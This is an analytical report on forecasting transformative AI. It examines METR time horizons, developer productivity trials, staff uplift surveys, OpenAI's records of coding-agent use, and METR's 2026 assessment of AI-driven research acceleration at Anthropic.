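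Since then horizons have grown faster than that trend. If growth this fast would occur in 60% of fast futures and 30% of ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is 2, which would raise a credence of 5% to just under 10%. This ratio is a rough judgement. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen faster since 2024, but the ratio shouldn't be multiplied by a second one for that rise, because reasoning models and reinforcement learning probably caused both accelerations. Further doublings on tasks that are easy to check should now change the probability less, since most forecasters expect them.

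Nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be for AI to transform the world. One working month is a natural milestone, but there is no special reason to treat it as the threshold. Someone else might choose ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours, because important research programmes take that long. Going from one month to ten years requires about seven doublings, which would take two and a half years at the post-2023 rate and nearly four at the older one. People who accept all the data on METR's chart could therefore still disagree by years about when AI will transform the world.

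Very long horizons may not be necessary. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, but many large projects can be split. AI Productivity reports that Ajeya Cotra expected horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 but thought the concept "starts to break down" at that length, partly because a month-long software project is usually dozens of smaller tasks that AI agents could do in parallel. A low success rate may also be enough for some goals, such as finding a proof that a computer can check, because only one of many attempts has to succeed.

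Long horizons on software tasks may not be sufficient for transformative AI. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an AI that can finish a month-long programming task might complete only tasks of a few minutes in some other job that a transformation depends on. Progress on tasks that are hard to check should therefore change the probability more than another doubling of the horizon on tasks that are easy to check. METR's staff have not yet found an AI-designed evaluation useful, and a model that regularly produced good ones would show some of the judgement that AI research requires.

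## How much AI speeds up programmers

Time horizons measure what an AI can finish by itself. To judge whether AI is speeding up its own development, forecasters would rather know its uplift, which is how much faster people work when they use it. With an uplift of 2x, a programmer does in one hour what would otherwise take two. Most of the evidence is about coding. It comes from experiments, which became harder to run as AI improved, and from surveys of people who tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

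### METR's 2025 trial

Earlier field studies found gains of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code. AI can raise those numbers without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by defining the tasks first and then measuring how long they took.

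Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks for METR using the AI tools of February to June 2025. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. If it was, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

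$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}}-1$$

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The times the developers predicted for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

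Screen recordings suggest some reasons for the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have helped a great deal. The models they tested are now long out of date, and the more lasting result is the gap between how people believed AI affected developers' speed and its measured effect.

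### Why the follow-up came out too low

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new recruits 4% less (−15% to +9%). These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

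METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation.

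One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in 2. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, including one such task, and AI saves 4% of the time on the other 80 hours. With AI, all the work takes 76.8 + 2 = 78.8 hours, an uplift of 1.27x. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from the trial, the measured uplift is 1.04x.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much this selection matters. It put the speedup at 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, and at 5% on the rest. Deliberately weighting the data towards high speedups raised the overall figure from 6% to 20%, still far below what many developers report. However, reweighting can't account for developers who never signed up.

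Developers also increasingly left an AI agent working on one task while they did another, so METR could not cleanly measure how long either task took. Better recruitment would not solve this problem. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on every task, which would stop developers from picking tasks but make it even harder to recruit AI enthusiasts. It concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that its method could no longer measure by how much.

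### What Anthropic's staff reported

AI companies can simply ask their employees. Anthropic has done so for several models:

| Model | Date | Uplift that staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Median 1.25x, among heavy users of its coding tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Median 2x, mean above 3x, among heavy users |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x, 16 people |
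| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Geometric mean 4x |

These figures don't really form one series, because the groups were small and the kind of average changes from row to row. The mean also fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, probably because of who answered rather than because the model was worse.

It is also unclear what 4x means. On the plainest reading, Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff gave up AI but worked four times as fast. Redwood Research doubts this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, because it would be a reason to expect transformative AI much sooner. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour. A commenter in the post's LessWrong discussion pointed out that the average of individual speedups does not determine how much faster the whole project goes. If half the steps in a project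 go four times as fast and the other half wait for a reviewer whose pace hasn't changed, the project finishes only 1.6 times as fast. Someone who replied accepted the point but doubted that it was the main reason for the gap.

In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's use of such a survey in its February risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse answer options, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Its objections apply equally to citing staff surveys as evidence of high uplift.

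### Why a steady bias matters less for the trend

Even if nobody believes the 4x, the surveys might still show how fast uplift is growing. Write *u* for true uplift and *r* for reported uplift, and suppose that staff always exaggerate the gain from AI by the same factor *k*:

$$r-1=k\,(u-1)$$

Comparing two surveys then makes *k* cancel:

$$\frac{r_2-1}{r_1-1}=\frac{u_2-1}{u_1-1}$$

Between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the reported gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 (1.25x uplift) to 3 (4x uplift). If staff had reported three times the true gain each time, true uplift would have gone from 1.08x to 2x. The true gain would still have risen twelvefold, so the reported growth rate would be correct even though the reported levels were far too high.

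Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use this argument in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A twelvefold rise in seven months is about 3.6 doublings, or one roughly every two months. They considered this too fast because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When they instead used the date on which a model that good would have arrived if progress had followed the trend, they got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of respect for the views of Greenblatt and Lifland, who both thought growth was slower.

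The bias doesn't cancel out if it grows between surveys. Suppose the first survey was accurate and the second reported three times the true gain. True uplift would then have risen from 1.25x to 2x, so the gain would have doubled only twice, and its doubling time would be 6.3 months instead of 3.5.

It also fails if the bias takes another form. METR's developers reported 1.25x when the true figure was 0.84x, and no constant *k* can turn a loss into a gain. Anthropic's first survey has the same median of 1.25x, so the true gain at that point might have been close to zero, which would make a growth rate calculated from it nearly meaningless.

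The bias might well grow as AI gets better, because people take on different work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. The two can differ a lot. For example, AI may save a researcher many hours on an interactive data dashboard that they would perhaps never have built by hand. According to ClawdBytes' *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Tech Worker Productivity* (2026), the median speed gain was 3x, while the median gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, up from 1.3x a year earlier.

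Those figures imply much slower growth than Anthropic's. A gain that rises from 0.3 to 1 in a year doubles about every 7 months, while one that rises from 0.3 to 0.4 doubles about every 29 months. Most respondents do not work at a leading AI company, where adoption may be faster, but the survey is much larger and its question is better.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks can affect measured time savings. From records of how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, METR estimated that AI cut the time needed for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR considers this a soft upper limit on the overall productivity gain, since people give AI the work it is good at.

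### From uplift to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project wants to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its August 2026 method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one makes sense because an uplift of 1x means that AI contributes nothing. If uplift is *u*₀ now, the threshold is *U* and the gain doubles every *d* months, the wait is

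$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimate for uplift in August 2026 was 2x. He treated METR's 1.04x as something like a lower bound and also considered the survey's 4x and Greenblatt's 1.7x. His threshold was 20x. To reach it, the gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that would take about 21 months, until May 2028.

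| Uplift now | Threshold | Doubling time | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 10 months | 42 months | February 2030 |

Starting from a speedup of 1.2x, close to METR's estimate for its returning developers, cuts the present gain to a fifth but adds only a year to the wait. The threshold matters even less. AI Futures Project's full model puts it at 32x, and the simple version uses 20x because the full model doesn't account for the fact that AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks. The doubling time matters most because the wait is proportional to it. If the bias in the surveys is steady, the growth rate, which determines the doubling time, is the one thing they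 measure well.

This is also why Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift to time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. By contrast, even moving the uplift threshold from 10x to 40x adds only about two doublings. Forecasters also get very different dates because they disagree about how sharply horizons will curve upwards as effective compute grows, whereas uplift should stay closer to an exponential. Lifland and colleagues concede that horizons are easier to measure, which seems to matter more than they suggest. According to an April comment in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a solid uplift trend would be much better evidence than METR's, but two surveys that use different kinds of average hardly amount to one.

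### What the forecast takes for granted

A reader of the August post asked why a speedup of any size should make a company willing to fire its programmers, since an AI that helps them work 20 times as fast might still produce nothing without them. Part of the answer is that, by definition, engineers at an uplift of 20x produce only a twentieth as much without AI as with it. The company would therefore rather lose the engineers than the AI if the AI alone could keep up more than 5% of the combined output. That is a small share, but an AI that still needs a person to approve every change would not reach it. The reader is right that evidence of AI working without programmers would be more direct.

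Steady growth is the other large assumption. If AI does a share *s* of the coding in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, uplift is 1/(1 − *s*). It reaches 2x when AI does half the work, 10x at 90% and 20x at 95%. Getting from 2x to 20x therefore means automating nine-tenths of the work people still do at 2x, which is likely to include the hardest tasks. But each further percentage point of automation adds more uplift than the last, and in the full model growth speeds up as the Automated Coder gets close. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suggests that trustworthiness could become the limit, because better technical skill stops helping much if people have to check everything an AI does.

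A rough test is to run the formula backwards. If uplift is 2x in August 2026 and the gain doubles every 5 months, uplift would have been about 1.3x in November 2025. That fits reasonably well with METR's two estimates for that period, 1.04x and 1.22x, which METR thought were too low. For April 2025 the formula gives 1.1x, but METR's trial found a slowdown. An exponentially growing gain is always positive, so the formula cannot describe those developers in that period, though engineers at AI companies may have been doing better.

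The forecasters are far more uncertain than the table shows. Their overall medians for an Automated Coder, if nobody deliberately slows development, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who gave a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070. In April, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. They found it somewhat encouraging that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all pointed to similar dates. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift figures. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had extended self-reported labour uplift to a harder milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, and got mid-2028. They put more weight on METR's investigation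 of progress at Anthropic.

### How far uplift should move the probability

A reported uplift of 1.25x should hardly change anyone's estimate, since developers in METR's study reported that speedup when AI was actually slowing them down. A reported 4x is stronger evidence, because even if staff overstated their speed by the same ratio as those developers, about 1.5, the true figure would still be about 2.7x. One might expect a report that high by April 2026 in 60% of fast futures and 30% of ordinary ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. This ratio should not be multiplied by the ratio of 2 for time horizons, because the same improvement in coding models probably produced both results.

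A trustworthy measurement would shift the probability more. Suppose an AI company let outsiders run a proper trial on its own engineers twice, a year apart, and the gain from AI at least quadrupled. With a 5-month doubling time, the gain should grow more than fivefold. If it would at least quadruple in 60% of fast futures and 12% of ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is 5, and seeing it happen would raise a credence of 5% to 21%. A smaller increase would lower it to 2.3%. Whoever ran the trial would have to pay engineers enough to work without AI for a while, which would cost more the larger the gain.

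## What OpenAI's records of its own research show

A trial needs engineers who will work without AI, but an AI company can also learn a lot from records of ordinary work. OpenAI has published two sets of figures from these records, *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a follow-up with the same main title in November. The figures show how much its researchers use coding agents, how often the agents succeed, and who came up with the ideas behind recent models.

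### How OpenAI scored its agents

The tasks came from researchers' everyday sessions with coding agents, so nobody had designed them as a test. For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had done what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any point on its chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

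Agents often had help. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents still failed about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks when nobody helped them. That failure rate is hard to reconcile with the announcement unless the intern gets a lot of direction.

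Success varied even more by type of work. Agents managed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). The Russian technology site iXBT also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). If success on each task were independent, an agent that had to launch a run, monitor it and write serving code would complete all three unaided only 7% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.25).

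The AI classifier is a weak point because work can look finished when it isn't. Such work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also inflate the rates, since AI tends to do best on tasks with a clear result.

### Activity and progress

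Researchers' use of agents has grown much faster than the agents' success rates. OpenAI values this use at the list prices it charges customers:

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

By October, agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at peak times, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

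These are measures of activity, which people can easily mistake for research results. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends the night fixing a serious bug. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reported that the typical research employee's "output" had risen 124-fold since December, but this evidently refers to use of the agents.

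Counts of code and experiments are only a little better. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong compared several of the November charts. Researchers' use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, had risen about tenfold since July. Lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold on a naive reading, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, perhaps because experiments need computing power as well as code.

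A record number of experiments does not necessarily mean faster progress. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, when OpenAI was restricting work on its strongest model, Astra, for security reasons. In one week that month, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the total hardly changed.

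Model quality is closer to a measure of progress. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's own index. Even that difference is doubtful, because the two indices use different benchmarks and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version. But the comparison may understate the agents' contribution, because most of the growth in their use has come since May and better research takes time to produce a better model.

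Part of the gap between activity and progress is a matter of arithmetic. If a step takes a share *w* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then for steps done one after another

$$\text{overall speedup}=\frac{1}{w_1/s_1+w_2/s_2+\cdots}$$

Suppose a project spends 50 days on coding, 30 on waiting for experiments and 20 on deciding what to try and what the results mean. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days instead of 100, a speedup of 1.8x. If coding becomes a hundred times as fast, the project still takes 50.5 days, because nearly all the remaining time goes to waiting and deciding. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of researchers' effort. High-level planning still accounted for a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in August.

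The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that someone can specify, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code but which release new versions only moderately faster. This is a good reason not to treat more code as more progress. It is weaker evidence that the bottleneck will last, because AI may also get better at deciding what to do.

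OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team would produce as much with agents and 60% of its people as with everyone and no agents, and output is proportional to team size, then agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. That matches Greenblatt's private estimate for Anthropic and is far below the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported.

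### Where the ideas came from

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea and said models had only helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

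This evidence consists of a few people's recollections, and it can be hard to tell who had an idea that came up in conversation. It still matters because deciding what to try is one of the steps most likely to slow research once coding is fast. Researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, although one had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

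A clear change here would be a strong indicator. Suppose the chance that researchers will credit AI with most of the main ideas behind a leading model within a year is 40% in fast futures and 5% in ordinary ones. If this happened, the likelihood ratio would be 8, enough to raise a 5% credence in rapid transformative AI to 30%. If it didn't happen, the credence would fall to 3.2%.

### Naam's case against the benchmarks

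Google DeepMind also published success rates by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though only for one period. Naam calculates from the two companies' figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

For comparison, Naam estimates how the latest models would score on METR's benchmark. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Extending that relationship gives horizons of roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's. Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend would predict.

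A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates supports him at 80% success but not at 50%. Treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates:

| Time horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
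| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew about as fast as METR's long-run trend, or a little faster. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but it is much less certain, because estimating it means extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. It is also sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests are impossible as written, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam says his allowance for such requests doesn't change his conclusions much, but the right size for it is uncertain.

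Much of the gap in levels may come from who does the work. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone familiar with the work, adjusting for the 5- to 18-fold difference METR found between outside contractors and maintainers would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. At 50% success, the gap is smaller even before this adjustment, since METR's uncertain estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is about five times the 2.2 hours in the table.

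Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean an AI company can safely leave an agent to do a job of that length. His evidence for slow growth is much weaker, and it depends on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

### What happens when the tasks change

Researchers give agents different work as the agents improve, and OpenAI warns that this could account for part of the rise in success rates. In the September data, agents' work on technical help and monitoring runs increased notably between January and August. These two kinds of task have the highest known success rates, so more of them would raise the average even if agents had not improved.

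It is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Take an extreme case in which every two-to-four-hour task in March involved serving code, with a 25% success rate, and agents never got any better. To reach 46% by October, 39% of the tasks would have had to switch to monitoring:

$$0.61\times25\%+0.39\times79\%\approx46\%$$

A shift that large in seven months seems implausible, so the agents probably did improve.

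Changes in delegation can also hide improvement. A researcher who trusts an agent more may give it vaguer or less familiar tasks that would still take a person three hours. Agents would then face harder tasks within the same time range, so their success rate would rise more slowly than their ability. OpenAI says that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level work, which supports this explanation for at least some of the slow growth that Naam found.

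The two effects work in opposite directions, so the rise from 23% to 46% is only modest evidence of rapid progress. Someone who has already taken METR's time horizons into account might expect a rise like this in 65% of fast futures and 50% of ordinary ones. That likelihood ratio of 1.3 would raise their credence in a fast future from 10% to 13%.

OpenAI could largely remove the problem by running its October agents on a sample of tasks from March. If that is impractical, it could publish monthly success rates for each type of work, so that outsiders could calculate the average for a fixed mix of tasks.

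### What AI companies now publish

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. It groups its own measures into inputs to research, the research process, and improvements in the resulting models. To describe the research process, it uses Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

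Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "led". That share was 26% in August 2026, according to Infobae. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no task that Claude did fully autonomously.

Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so the two figures are not comparable. For example, if OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents completed 46% of those, agents would be completing 23% of all such tasks. Comparing the companies would require both to publish the share of work they delegate and the share of that work that agents finish without help, preferably for each of Epoch AI's six phases.

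## METR's investigation of progress at Anthropic

AI companies choose which figures about their own research to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR far more access than usual. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined the company's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. One prominent forecaster moved his expected date for an AI that can take over AI research about three years earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

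### What the index measures

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indices use item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

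$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where *σ* is the S-shaped function that METR also uses for time horizons. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points higher scores 73%, and one 30 points higher scores 95%. Ten more points would then add only about three percentage points to the score, so comparing the strongest models requires harder benchmarks.

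Fitting the formula to all known scores at once puts every model and benchmark on one scale, even if two models were never tested on the same benchmark. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, Anthropic's version (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these models and benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with a public ECI score. The mix of tasks probably differs too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and more multi-step work by agents, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of ECI. He would watch AECI more closely, because coding matters more for speeding up AI research.

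Anthropic looks for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a chosen date and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1.9 means that the index gained 1.9 times as many points per year after that date. Even a constant slope would mean exponential growth in 80% time horizons if they double with every five points, as Naam estimated for ECI. Doubling the slope would then halve their doubling time.

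### What METR saw and found

METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, and figures on headcount, code and spending on agents. Its staff also interviewed about 15 key people on topics agreed in advance. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. However, AI companies give it access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

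Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two. Most of the METR staff on the project thought the overall rate of progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. They limited this judgement to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade.

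Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7x in its published documentation for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

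These models also matter for the shape of the trend. With public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule this out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

The philosopher Toby Ord is less convinced. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that gain. His reading requires the gain to equal about six months of progress at the old pace, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 years' worth. That is large but not absurd. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says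 the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously.

| Source of estimate | Speedup | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 documentation | At least 1.5x | Published in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7x | Without the newest unreleased models |
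| METR, AECI trend | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | With the newest unreleased models |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2x (1.3x to 3x) | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |
| Ord | 1.4x | AECI trend, allowing for a one-off jump |

METR repeated the AECI analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models, and almost every version gave a figure near 2. These checks can't correct for a baseline that was too low, and METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

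Anthropic's speedup also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with earlier Anthropic models. This could mean Anthropic was catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but says that checking what he could with public data convinced him of it.

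The index could also understate progress. On AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month's progress. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says it scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Similarly, METR notes that progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI is now solving famous problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

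### How METR attributed the speedup to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. The public part of its argument consists mostly of ruling out other explanations. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, because Anthropic's use of computation had already been growing before October 2025. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted so long.

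The timing fits an AI-based explanation, because Claude became able to write code by itself for hours around October 2025. Researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One described colleagues finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. Claude still mostly assisted people, but METR saw early signs of it doing research autonomously in several parts of the training process.

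None of this evidence supports a figure close to 80%. Ruling out other causes works only if the list of them is complete, and a company that trains a new model every month or two changes many things at once. The industry has also seen a change of this size before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, which roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

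Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, not AI assistance. This is compatible with METR's view that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. But it means that the 80% describes the pace in October 2026, not the whole year. Readers cannot check how METR estimated AI's share for that month, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

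At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic gains an extra 0.9 years of progress each year. Attributing 80% of that to AI gives 0.72 years, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same share gives 1.24x with METR's low figure of 1.3, 2.6x with its high figure of 3, and 1.3x with Ord's figure.

### How a 12-fold uplift fits a 1.9-fold pace

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR had criticised one of Anthropic's earlier staff surveys in May, and it considered these polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

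Even so, the 12x and 1.9x figures are consistent, because the work that AI does not speed up limits the overall speedup, as with faster coding at OpenAI. If half the work goes 12 times as fast and the rest does not speed up, the overall speedup is 1.85x. It reaches 1.9x if the faster share is 52%. With half the work accelerated, going from 6x to 12x raises the overall speedup only from 1.7x to 1.85x, so staff could report twice the uplift within months while the company's pace barely changed.

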